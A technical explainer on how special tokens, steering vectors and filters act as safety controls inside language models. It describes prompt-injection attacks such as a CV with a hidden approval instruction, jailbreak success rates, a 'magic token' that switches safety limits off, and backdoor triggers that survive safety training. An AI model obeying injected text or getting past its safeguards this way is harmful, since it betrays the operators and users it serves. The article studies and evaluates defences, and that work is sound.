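# Special tokens and steering vectors as safety controls inside language models: how they work and how they fail

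## Where a token, a steering vector and a filter act

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text. It estimates how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to answer questions and to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. The refusals are not fully reliable, so developers add safeguards that work at inference time, when the finished model turns a user's input into an output.

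An external filter is a classifier outside the model that reads the user's text or the model's answer and can block it, log it or send it elsewhere. Special tokens and steering vectors act inside the model. A developer can insert a special token, which is an entry in the model's vocabulary that stands for a role, a mode or a signal instead of ordinary text. The developer can also add a steering vector to the numbers the model computes between input and output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. Filters belong to the system. Tokens and steering vectors are harder to classify, because the operator switches them on but they take effect only through the model's own computation.

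To see how the three controls differ, suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a laptop. The request is harmless, though it contains the word "kill".

### From a request to one sequence of tokens

If the operator runs an input filter, the filter scores the text of each request before the language model receives it. It then passes the request to the model or blocks it.

A request that passes the filter goes to the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that the model can handle.

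The model receives the user's question along with any earlier turns of the conversation and, usually, a system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions. A short script called a chat template writes these messages out one after another, adding special tokens to mark where each begins and ends and whose it is. The traditional roles are system, user and assistant (the model), as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). For the laptop question, the sequence would contain the operator's instructions between an opening and a closing marker, then the question between its own markers, and would end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn and prompts the model to answer. If a programmer leaves out that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose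 software many developers use to run open models.

Each developer chooses these role tokens during training, and there is no common standard. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families mark the same role with entirely different special tokens. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that use different markers even though both started from the same base model, and warns that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse. The markers have no built-in meaning. A base model has only a few special tokens, such as those that begin and end a sequence. Role tokens gain meaning because developers put all later training conversations in the same format.

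A control token is a special token, or a learned embedding, that an operator inserts to switch a behaviour on or off. It relies on the same kind of learning, so it does nothing useful until training has tied the behaviour to it. Hugging Face's guide also uses "control tokens" for role markers, which show whose words come next. In the narrower sense used here, a control token changes how the model behaves, whoever is talking.

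The model receives everything, including the operator's instructions and the user's text, as one flat sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database. A database engine handles both instructions and data, but a programmer can write a query so that the engine can never run a user's text as a command. Inside a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". His example of prompt injection is a recruiter's program that asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. That sentence arrives in the same sequence as the recruiter's instructions, so the model may act on it.

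Role tokens help because a developer can train the model to prioritize whatever follows the system marker. But David C regards such training as an attempt to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have one. Control tokens have the same problem, because the model's response to them is a learned tendency that other text in the sequence can override. An operator must also make sure that nobody else can insert one.

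### Between the layers

The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. To add a special token, a developer adds a row to this table and trains the numbers in it. The developer can also train a list of numbers directly, without assigning it any text, and place it in the sequence where an embedding would go. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers for each token.

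Each layer does two things. Its attention part gathers information from the current token and the ones before it, and its feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it finds. Each adds its result to what is already there, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as follows for the token at position $i$ and layer $l$:

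$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The activation $x_i^l$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ at layer $l$. $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stands for the activations of that token and all earlier ones after layer $l-1$. The residual stream is the running activation that each layer reads and adds to, so at any point it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This view comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls it the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

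Since the layers work by adding to the stream, an operator's software can add a steering vector to it too. The vector is a chosen direction, which the software multiplies by a number called the steering strength. If the direction corresponds to refusing, the later layers receive a stream with more refusal in it. The software need not add the vector near the final layer, because information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes in its technical background that the shared stream also lets a researcher who has found a direction at one layer study it at others.

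The layers that read the stream are not linear, so steering is not guaranteed to work just because the stream is a sum. The layers rescale an activation before using it, so a very large steering vector shrinks the share of everything else they receive. They then pass the result through nonlinear functions, where doubling the input does not necessarily double the output. A vector's effect on the answer therefore has to be tested by experiment, even though the architecture shows where the vector can be added.

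Other devices work on the same activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations without changing them. It might give a high score when they resemble those from known harmful requests. A gate is a rule that decides, for each input or token, whether a control acts, and it can use a probe's score to do so. Without a gate, a vector that pushes towards refusal pushes as hard on the harmless laptop question about a frozen process as on any other input. With a gate that uses a probe, the vector acts on that question only if the probe wrongly scores it as harmful. Activation capping keeps an activation's component along a chosen direction within a set limit, and changes the activation only when the component would go past that limit.

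### From logits to an answer

Attention looks only backwards, so the last position in the sequence is the only one with access to the whole input, and the model predicts the next token from there. It multiplies the final activation at that position by another table of learned numbers, the unembedding matrix, and gets one score for every vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, with $z_k$ as the logit of token $k$:

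$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Software then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model produces its end-of-sequence token.

A model computes logits for special tokens as it does for every other entry in its vocabulary, so a developer can train it to emit a warning token when a request, or the model's own text, is harmful or calls for a refusal. The operator's software can step in when the token appears or when its probability passes a threshold. The user need not see any of this. Lambert notes that developers usually leave the prompt out of the training objective, so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict questions. The model therefore learns to produce a warning token in its answer, but only to respond to a control token in the prompt.

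An output filter can read the answer after the model generates it and withhold it. Like the input filter, it works on text, and an operator can replace it without changing the model. Many developers use several safeguards together so that the failure of one does less harm, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. This makes testing harder, because testers can't tell what caused a refusal just by seeing it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from refusals in the models' replies. A test of an in-model control needs the same separation, or testers may attribute the control's effect to the filter, or the reverse.

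### Who can reach the controls

How much protection these controls give depends on the attacker's access. Someone with text access can only send text, through a chat window or a programming interface, and read the replies. The operator's computers run the model, insert the control token, add the steering vector and apply the filters. Such an attacker is therefore limited to jailbreaking, which means writing prompts designed to get past the safeguards.

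Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can run the model on their own machine. For an open-weight model, that includes anyone who downloads it. They can leave out the control token, the steering vector or the filter, ignore the warning token, and train the model further. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) limits its analysis of attacks to prompting because attacks that need the weights, or a service for fine-tuning them, require a different set-up. Customers of a fine-tuning service can change the weights without ever holding them. Tests with hostile prompts therefore don't show whether a control would survive an attacker who holds the weights or can fine-tune them.

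The same division limits who can build each control. A company that rents a model through an ordinary text interface cannot add a row to the embedding table or a vector between two layers unless the provider offers a way to do so. It can still use prompts and external filters.

### How to judge a control

For every control on the path, we can ask whether it changes the behaviour, whether it does so on new inputs, and what else it changes.

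For controls against misuse, the usual measure of the first is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer in a given test. *ACTR* (2026) gives it as a formula over a set $D$ of requests:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{Q_i \in D} \mathbb{I}(Q_i)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(Q_i)$ is 1 if the response fulfils the harmful purpose of request $Q_i$ and 0 if the model refuses. A person, a program that looks for set phrases, or another language model can make this judgement. The figure means little unless it is compared with one from the same model on the same requests with the control switched off.

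Attack success rates are less comparable than they look. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare and the tests measure those quantities validly. Counting attempts differently is a common way to break the first condition. If an attack has a 5% chance of success on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A paper could report either number as the "attack success rate".

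The second question concerns distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to build a control and those it receives in use. A developer might derive a steering vector from short English questions and then deploy it in long conversations, in other languages, or in a program that reads web pages. This can lead to out-of-distribution failure, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a model or system ceasing to perform its intended function on inputs, environments or tasks that training did not include. Attackers have good reason to look for such inputs. Even a high score on held-back examples from the same collection is therefore weak evidence that the control will work in use.

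A control may also make the model less accurate or less fluent, which tests of general ability can detect. Those tests are poor at detecting over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) notes that standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding do not isolate refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. Researchers often measure these refusals with a test set called XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe counterparts. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives "kill a process" as an example of a safe prompt. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses both kinds of prompt because a model can look less harmful simply by refusing more of everything. A model that refuses every request is useless, even though its attack success rate is zero.

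*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the fraction of harmless prompts that the model refuses, directly or indirectly. Measuring it requires a separate judge because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains, the judge for attack success checks for harmful content. If the model refuses to help the user with the frozen laptop, that judge will correctly label the reply safe and miss the unnecessary refusal.

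## Training tokens that an operator switches on

To tie a behaviour to a control token, a developer sorts training examples by label, such as "polite" or "offensive", and puts a different token before the examples in each group. The model then learns to predict the next token as usual, with the control token as part of its input. If one token regularly precedes polite text, the model makes fewer errors by predicting polite text after it. Once the model is in use, the operator inserts the token for the desired label.

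A language model estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$. When an operator adds a control token $c$, the model estimates $p(y \mid c, x)$ instead. A developer can train the model to respond to control tokens by adjusting its weights, or can freeze the weights and train only the embeddings of the new tokens.

### Good and bad tags in pretraining

An early example is the language model CTRL (Keskar and colleagues, 2019). Each of its training documents began with control codes, tokens that stood for some property of the document, so that a user could later ask for text with that property. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) applied the same idea to keeping undesirable content out of a model's output. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tagged each sentence, or each line of computer code, instead of each document, and found that this worked substantially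 better.

Their models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, and they trained them from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. In one experiment, a classifier scored every training sentence for toxicity, meaning rude or offensive content. Sentences that passed a threshold got a "good" token in front of them and the others got a "bad" one. Two further experiments applied the same method to personal information, such as email addresses, and to Python code that broke a style guide. For a document with segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$ and tags $c^1, \dots, c^n$, training minimised

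$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the whole sequence. This is the ordinary pretraining loss, applied to text with tags in it. The model still learns from offensive sentences, which it could not do if the researchers had deleted them, but it learns to expect them after the bad tag.

To generate text, the researchers started each sample with the good token. The model had learned to predict the tags as well as the text, so it could have produced a bad token partway through and continued with offensive text. They prevented this by setting the probability of the bad token to zero at every step.

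The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the tags. The classifier that scored the samples had also labelled the training data, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write hostile prompts over ten rounds, each building on the most successful prompts so far. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged model's scores remained up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but they kept rising from round to round and had not levelled off by the tenth.

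The tags reduced general ability on language tasks only slightly. The tagged models were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, and close to them on a standard set of language-understanding tests. They were worse than ordinary models at writing working Python programs, and on that task the simpler method of discarding badly styled training code did at least as well as tagging. The tagged models' samples were also somewhat less varied.

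The tags worked less well when they were added late in training. Korbak and colleagues trained models on half or nine-tenths of the text without tags, then added tags for the rest. The score on personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for the second half and 0.0023 with tags for only the last tenth. Under attack, the model with tags throughout took ten rounds to become as bad as a late-tagged model was after one. Adding new tokens to a trained model also noticeably reduced both safety and general ability for the first 100 million tokens, even though the researchers set the new embeddings close to the average of the existing ones to soften the change.

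Few operators can pretrain a model, and the newer methods below all start from an existing one. Researchers still tag harmful text in pretraining, but mainly to make the model itself emit a warning.

### Magic tokens: three modes under secret strings

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) train one model to respond in three modes. In the first, the model gives lawful and constructive answers. In the second, it answers without safety limits so that internal staff can look for weaknesses. In the third, it refuses. The operator selects a mode with what the paper calls a magic token, a random string of letters and digits that the server adds to the system prompt, where the user can't see it. Unlike a new special token, this string doesn't need its own row in the embedding table.

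The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and had it write its own training data. For each of about 11,000 English prompts on risky subjects, the model produced one response in each mode, following a written safety policy. The researchers then mixed these with about 40,000 ordinary chat examples and fine-tuned the model on everything at once. For a prompt $x$, a mode string $b$ and the response $y^{b}$ that belongs to that mode, the loss is the standard one for fine-tuning:

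$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,\,b,\,y^{b})} \log p_\theta(y^{b} \mid x, b)$$

The same prompt appears with three different answers, so the model can learn which one to give only from the string.

A classifier scored each response 0 if it was unsafe, 1 if it was a refusal and 2 if it was safe and useful. The researchers reported the total as a percentage of the maximum, so a model that refused everything would score 50. Across five English test sets, the original Qwen3-8B scored 78.3 and the constructive mode scored 97.6. A conventional two-stage method, fine-tuning followed by training on preferences between pairs of answers, also scored 97.6, so the strings added switchable modes without lowering safety.

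That classifier was the company's own. In a second evaluation, the researchers took a majority vote of three openly available classifiers on six test sets. The share of safe responses rose from 70.8% for the original model to 97.4% for the constructive mode of a version trained in both English and Chinese. Average helpfulness on the same prompts fell from 0.50 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of those prompts ask for something harmful, so the developer wants some of that fall. Si and colleagues did not test mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so the effect on general ability is unknown.

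The modes varied in reliability. The constructive mode produced safe and useful responses 95.8% of the time, and the refusal mode produced refusals 88.6% of the time. The unfiltered mode produced unsafe responses only 67.8% of the time, partly because many test prompts were harmless.

The refusal mode also refuses many harmless requests. The model refused 84% of the 450 prompts in XSTest, 250 of which are harmless. Even if it refused every harmful prompt, it must have refused about 70% of the harmless ones. It would probably also refuse a question about how to kill a frozen process. The mode's precision therefore depends on what triggers it, and Si and colleagues suggest having a moderation filter insert the refusal string when it flags a request. In the constructive mode, the model refused only about 1% of the XSTest prompts.

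### MOSAIC: separate tokens for separate rules

Three modes are too coarse for an operator whose rules depend on the user. A service might discuss alcohol with adults but not with children, or gambling in one country but not in another. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) trains a model to reason through a hierarchy of risk categories and respond differently to each. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each category its own control tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

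The researchers used five categories: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. Each category has a few learned embeddings, which the operator places before the request when the rule applies. Training changes only these embeddings. With five embeddings per category on Llama-3.1-8B, it adjusts about 20,000 numbers per category, compared with 33.6 million in the fine-tuning they used for comparison.

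Each training example consists of a request $x$ and a set $S$ of active categories, whose embeddings together form $\mathbf{z}_S$. If the request belongs to an active category, the target is a fixed refusal $r$ and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid \mathbf{z}_S, x)$$

On its own, this loss would teach the embeddings to cause refusals of everything. For requests that the active rules do not cover, the researchers therefore combined the ordinary language-modelling loss with a penalty:

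$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(p^{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p^{\text{ctrl}}(\cdot \mid \mathbf{z}_S, x)\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities with the control tokens ($p^{\text{ctrl}}$) depart from those of the same model without them ($p^{\text{base}}$). It is zero when the tokens don't change these probabilities. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Over-refusal was lowest with $\lambda$ between 0.8 and 1.2 and rose below and above that range.

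The test requests were ones that mainstream models normally answer, so a refusal showed the effect of the tokens rather than earlier safety training. With MOSAIC's tokens and one active category, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8% of forbidden requests and wrongly refused 4.3% of the others. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 99.4% and 7.3%, and written rules in the prompt gave 76.7% and 10.2%. Written rules worked less well as more were added, and with four active categories the model refused only 44.5% of forbidden requests. With MOSAIC's tokens for four categories, it refused all of them and wrongly refused 1.8% of the others. The tokens barely changed this model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (0.552 without them, 0.551 with them), and lowered a smaller model's score by about one point.

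The tokens combine this well only because Peng and colleagues trained them together. Five categories can form 31 combinations, and the number roughly doubles with each new category. The researchers limited the training by setting a fixed amount for all pairs together, another for all triples and so on, instead of a fixed amount for each combination. When they trained each category's tokens separately, the rate of correct refusals fell to about 50% with two categories active and 33% with three. Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to one category's tokens overriding the rest, which would produce roughly these rates.

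An operator can add a category later without starting over. The researchers began with two categories on the 8-billion-parameter model, then trained tokens for a third while keeping the old tokens fixed. Correct refusals fell from 99.8% to 99.4%, and over-refusal from 4.3% to 2.1%.

These figures come from 600 test requests produced in the same way as the training requests, so they show little about performance under distribution shift. Peng and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks, so the results don't show how often the control would fail in the obvious case of a teenager who rewords a question about betting to get around the rule.

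### DefensiveTokens: a few embeddings against prompt injection

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five embeddings to make a model ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email. The model's provider trains the embeddings once and publishes them with the model. Developers who build on the model can put the embeddings before the input when it includes untrusted text and leave them out otherwise, in which case the model works exactly as before.

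The training data consisted of 51,000 instruction examples. The researchers left half unchanged and planted an injected instruction in each of the rest. In both cases the target $y$ was the answer that the undefended model gave to the clean version. For an input $x$ and the five embeddings $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_{\theta,t}(y \mid [t; x])$$

where $[t; x]$ means that the embeddings come first. Only $t$ changes. The model therefore learns to carry on with the user's task as if the injection were absent, and using its own earlier answers as targets keeps its style the same. Training took an hour on four data-centre graphics processors.

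Chen and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the largest test set, with 31,000 examples, simple injections succeeded 27% of the time without a defence and 0.24% with the tokens. Fine-tuning the whole model with the same loss gave a similar result. Repeating the user's task after the untrusted text, a common defence that needs no training, reduced the success rate to 11%.

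Attacks optimised automatically against the specific model were much harder to stop. The tokens lowered their average success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%, with rates on individual models ranging from 24.6% to 73.6%. Fine-tuning the whole model brought the average down to about 29%. When the models were operating software tools, the tokens cut attack success rates to below 3% on three of the models, but only from 23.5% to 15.8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

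The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. A judge model picked the four models' answers over GPT-4 Turbo's just under 30% of the time, with or without the tokens. On a second set of instructions, the average was about one point lower with the tokens. Chen and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Nothing in their loss rewards refusing more, since the target is always an answer to the user's actual request, but an operator would still have to check whether refusals increase.

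The method depends on details that an operator could easily get wrong. Placing five embeddings at the end of the input instead of the beginning stopped every simple attack on Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered the rate at which the judge preferred the model's answers from 28.5% to 5.1%. A single embedding trained with a learning rate ten times too low gave no protection. Random starting values worked better than the embeddings of ordinary words. However, *First Token Matters* (2026), which trains a single safety embedding for reasoning models on 1,000 examples, starts from the embedding of the word "Safety". Its aim is to prevent harmful answers, and what works for that aim may not work for Chen and colleagues' tokens, which they say are not meant for jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

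### An outside test of DefensiveTokens

Most of the evidence for these controls comes from the people who designed them. One exception is Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). In it, a model read several people's opinions on a policy question and wrote a statement of their common view. Each attack replaced one opinion with an injected instruction, and Gudiño-Rosero counted how often this changed the statement's overall verdict (agree, disagree or ambiguous).

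With no defence, it changed in 57.9% of cases. Gudiño-Rosero then trained 20 DefensiveTokens for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already had preference training against injections. The rate fell to 46–47%, a range the thesis gives jointly for DefensiveTokens and SecAlign++, a defence that changes the model's weights. The preference training also contributed to this modest improvement, so it is unclear how much came from the tokens.

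Another result in the thesis suggests that this is not a failure of DefensiveTokens. A separate filter found and removed 99.3% of the injections, but the verdict still changed in 47.7% of cases, so most of the remaining changes must have a cause other than the model obeying injected instructions. Gudiño-Rosero notes that models are bad at the counting needed to find a majority. Training the model to tally the opinions first, combined with the filter and a structured summary of each opinion, lowered the rate to 20.2%. A defence that only blocks injections may not be able to do much better than 46% on this task.

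*PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences against prompt injection, found that leading defences that had looked robust in their original tests generalised poorly to other tasks and attacks. Its main comparison covers eight defences, including SecAlign++ but not DefensiveTokens.

### Combining, leaking and retraining

The table compares the four methods on the points that matter most once a control is in use.

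| Method | What training changes | Combinations tested | Nearest test of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad tags | The model's weights, in pretraining | None | None |
| Magic tokens | The model's weights, in fine-tuning | A mode with a national policy | Wrong and missing strings |
| MOSAIC | About 20,000 numbers per category | Up to four categories | None |
| DefensiveTokens | About 20,000 numbers in total | None | An attacker who knows the embeddings |

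Magic tokens can be combined to a limited extent. The bilingual model uses one string for the mode and another for the policy, American or Chinese, and its constructive mode scored above 95 in both languages. None of these papers tests two of the methods together, but MOSAIC's failure with separately trained tokens suggests that a MOSAIC token and a DefensiveToken, for example, might not both keep working in the same prompt.

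A leak matters most for magic tokens, because one of the strings switches the safety limits off. Si and colleagues tested wrong guesses. The bilingual model scored 90.8 on the English tests with a random string and 94.0 with no system prompt. Both scores are below the 97.5 of its constructive mode but well above the original model's 78.3, so a wrong guess does not switch the safety limits off. They did not test an attacker who has the right string and types it into a chat. The closest evidence comes from the unfiltered mode, where the English model had the correct string in its system prompt and gave unsafe responses to 87% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The string may have less effect in a user's message than in the system prompt, but an operator should not rely on that.

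A leaked mode string is harder to replace than a leaked password, which an operator can change in minutes. The model's weights tie the behaviour to that particular string, so the developer would have to train the model again. Si and colleagues withheld the model with the unfiltered mode and published a version without it, which is safer for anyone who doesn't need the mode. *Safe Transformer* (2026) uses a single bit inside the network as its switch. The operator can set the bit directly, so there is no string for a user to type.

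Learned embeddings are less exposed because a user can type a string but not a list of 4,096 numbers. The values that Chen and colleagues learned for Llama-3.1-8B are also, on average, over a hundred times larger than those in the model's ordinary vocabulary. Their optimised attacks assumed that the attacker knew the embeddings, so the 48.8% success rate already includes the effect of a leak. MOSAIC's tokens can only add refusals, so a user who somehow inserted them would mostly get a more restricted model. However, if a developer gives any of these embeddings a name in the vocabulary, the input channel, rather than training, must ensure that the tokenizer does not convert that name into the token when it appears in a user's text.

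None of these papers measures whether a control still works after later fine-tuning. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because companies routinely fine-tune models for new tasks. The embeddings in DefensiveTokens and MOSAIC are fitted to one set of weights and may not work with another. Gudiño-Rosero trained new DefensiveTokens for the modified Llama model instead of reusing published ones. Training them takes an hour, so a developer can repeat it after every update.

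Further fine-tuning changes the weights that link a magic token to its behaviour, so it could weaken the constructive and refusal modes without anyone noticing. The unfiltered mode could also survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared, and found that the behaviour persisted through further safety training. Si and colleagues cite this work but argue that their strings differ because the operator knows about them and controls them. In both cases, however, training ties a harmful behaviour to a particular piece of text. A developer who retrains a model to remove such a mode should then test for it with the original string.

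## Training tokens that the model emits as a warning

Korbak and colleagues stopped their model from producing the bad token, but a developer can instead use the model's prediction of such a token as a warning. Depending on the token's probability, the operator's software lets the answer through, makes the model refuse, or stops the answer partway. The operator does not have to run a second model.

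### Refusal tokens at the start of an answer

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put one of two new tokens in front of every answer in their fine-tuning data: a refusal token if the answer was a refusal, and a respond token if it was not. After training, the model emits one of the two before anything else, and the rest of the answer usually matches it. The operator picks a threshold $T$ between 0 and 1, and the software inserts the refusal token $r$ whenever its probability for a request $x$ is higher:

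$$p_\theta(r \mid x) > T$$

Lowering $T$ produces more refusals. The operator can also add a fixed number $b$, called a logit bias, to the token's logit before the softmax. This multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$, or about 55 for a bias of 4. Without such a token, a developer has to change the share of refusals in the training data and retrain the model to get a different refusal rate.

The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on a general chat collection and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply answer. Its five categories are safety, incomplete questions, questions with no determinate answer, requests for things the model cannot do, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person with opinions. They also added about 1,000 contrast examples, which are acceptable requests that resemble unacceptable ones.

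The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. The model wrongly refused 18.2% of the 379 without the new tokens, 13.3% with a single refusal token, and 11.6% with five tokens, one for each category. The F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were right with the share of the 1,000 requests that the model refused, rose from 0.918 to 0.940 with one token and 0.935 with five. Average scores on general ability hardly changed.

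These gains have little to do with dangerous requests, because the model without the tokens already refused 99.2% of requests in the safety category. The contrast examples also did more than the tokens to limit over-refusal. Without those examples, the model wrongly refused about a third of the acceptable requests, with or without a refusal token. Jain and colleagues assumed that users were not malicious, so the results don't show how well the token works against jailbreaks.

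Separate tokens let an operator be stricter about one kind of request without being stricter about everything. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1 for the two categories that the model refused least reliably, humanizing and indeterminate requests. Refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% for humanizing requests and from 85.6% to 93.6% for indeterminate ones, while over-refusal rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. The same threshold on the model with a single refusal token raised over-refusal from 13.3% to 22.8%. A logit bias of 4 on the two categories worked almost as well as the lower threshold.

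Finding these thresholds took little compute, because the software only had to run the model once per request and read the first token. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same requests they used for the final test, so the improvement may be smaller on new requests.

The token doesn't always match the response that follows. Of 1,048 responses that began with the single refusal token, the judge model classified 29 as real answers. Of 323 that began with the respond token, it classified 46, or 14%, as refusals. An operator who logs only the tokens would miss some refusals.

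### Choosing a threshold: an invented example

In this made-up example, an operator tests a model on eight requests, four of them harmful, and reads the refusal token's probability for each.

| Request | Harmful? | Probability | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a nerve agent | Yes | 0.97 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Write an email that impersonates a bank | Yes | 0.62 | Refuses | Refuses |
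| Track an ex-partner's phone in secret | Yes | 0.34 | Answers | Refuses |
| Write a usable scam email "for a novel" | Yes | 0.12 | Answers | Answers |
| Explain gas warfare for a history essay | No | 0.41 | Answers | Refuses |
| Kill a frozen process | No | 0.27 | Answers | Refuses |
| Explain how banks spot scam emails | No | 0.16 | Answers | Answers |
| Cook lentil soup | No | 0.01 | Answers | Answers |

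At a threshold of 0.5, the model misses two of the four harmful requests and refuses no harmless ones. At 0.2, it misses one harmful request but refuses two harmless ones. To catch the last harmful request, the operator would have to lower the threshold below 0.12, and the model would then also refuse the question about how banks spot scams.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. If a missed harm costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and an unnecessary refusal costs $C_{\text{over}}$, refusing is the cheaper choice when $p \cdot C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \cdot C_{\text{over}}$, where $p$ is the probability that the request is harmful. This gives a threshold of

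$$T^* = \frac{C_{\text{over}}}{C_{\text{over}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

An operator who considers the two mistakes equally bad should use a threshold of 0.5, or 0.2 if they consider a missed harm four times as bad. But the formula works only if the token's probability is close to the real probability of harm, which the operator has to check.

The trade-off also depends on what share of requests are harmful. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 real requests are harmful, and that the lower threshold catches 25 more of them but also refuses an extra 1% of the harmless ones. That is 999 more unnecessary refusals, or about 40 for each additional harmful request caught. In a test set that is half harmful, the same rates would give only one unnecessary refusal for every 25 additional harmful requests caught.

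### Red flag tokens at any point in an answer

A model emits a refusal token before its answer, so the token can reflect only what the model has computed from the request. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens*, trained models to emit a warning at any point in a harmful answer. The model can therefore still emit the warning after an attack has got it past the first few words, whereas a model trained only to refuse at the start may continue answering.

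Each harmful training example has a request $\hat{x}$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. The researchers pick a random position $i$ in the answer and insert the red flag token $f$ there. The first part of the loss trains the model to predict the token at every position from a minimum offset $k$ up to $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}} = -\sum_{k \le j \le i} \log \pi_\theta(f \mid \hat{x}, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

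The second part is a KL penalty, like the one in MOSAIC, on the text after the token. It keeps the model's predictions there close to those of the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which never saw the token:

$$D_{\text{after}} = \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_{\ge i} \mid \hat{x}, \hat{y}_{<i}, f)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{y}_{\ge i} \mid \hat{x}, \hat{y}_{<i})\big)$$

A third part, $D_{\text{benign}}$, does the same for answers to harmless requests. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three.

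The model therefore learns to flag a harmful answer without learning to stop writing it. Unlike a refusal token, which changes the rest of the answer, a red flag protects people only if the operator's software acts on it. This training has the advantage of changing the model very little, and a developer can add the flag to a model that already has ordinary safety training.

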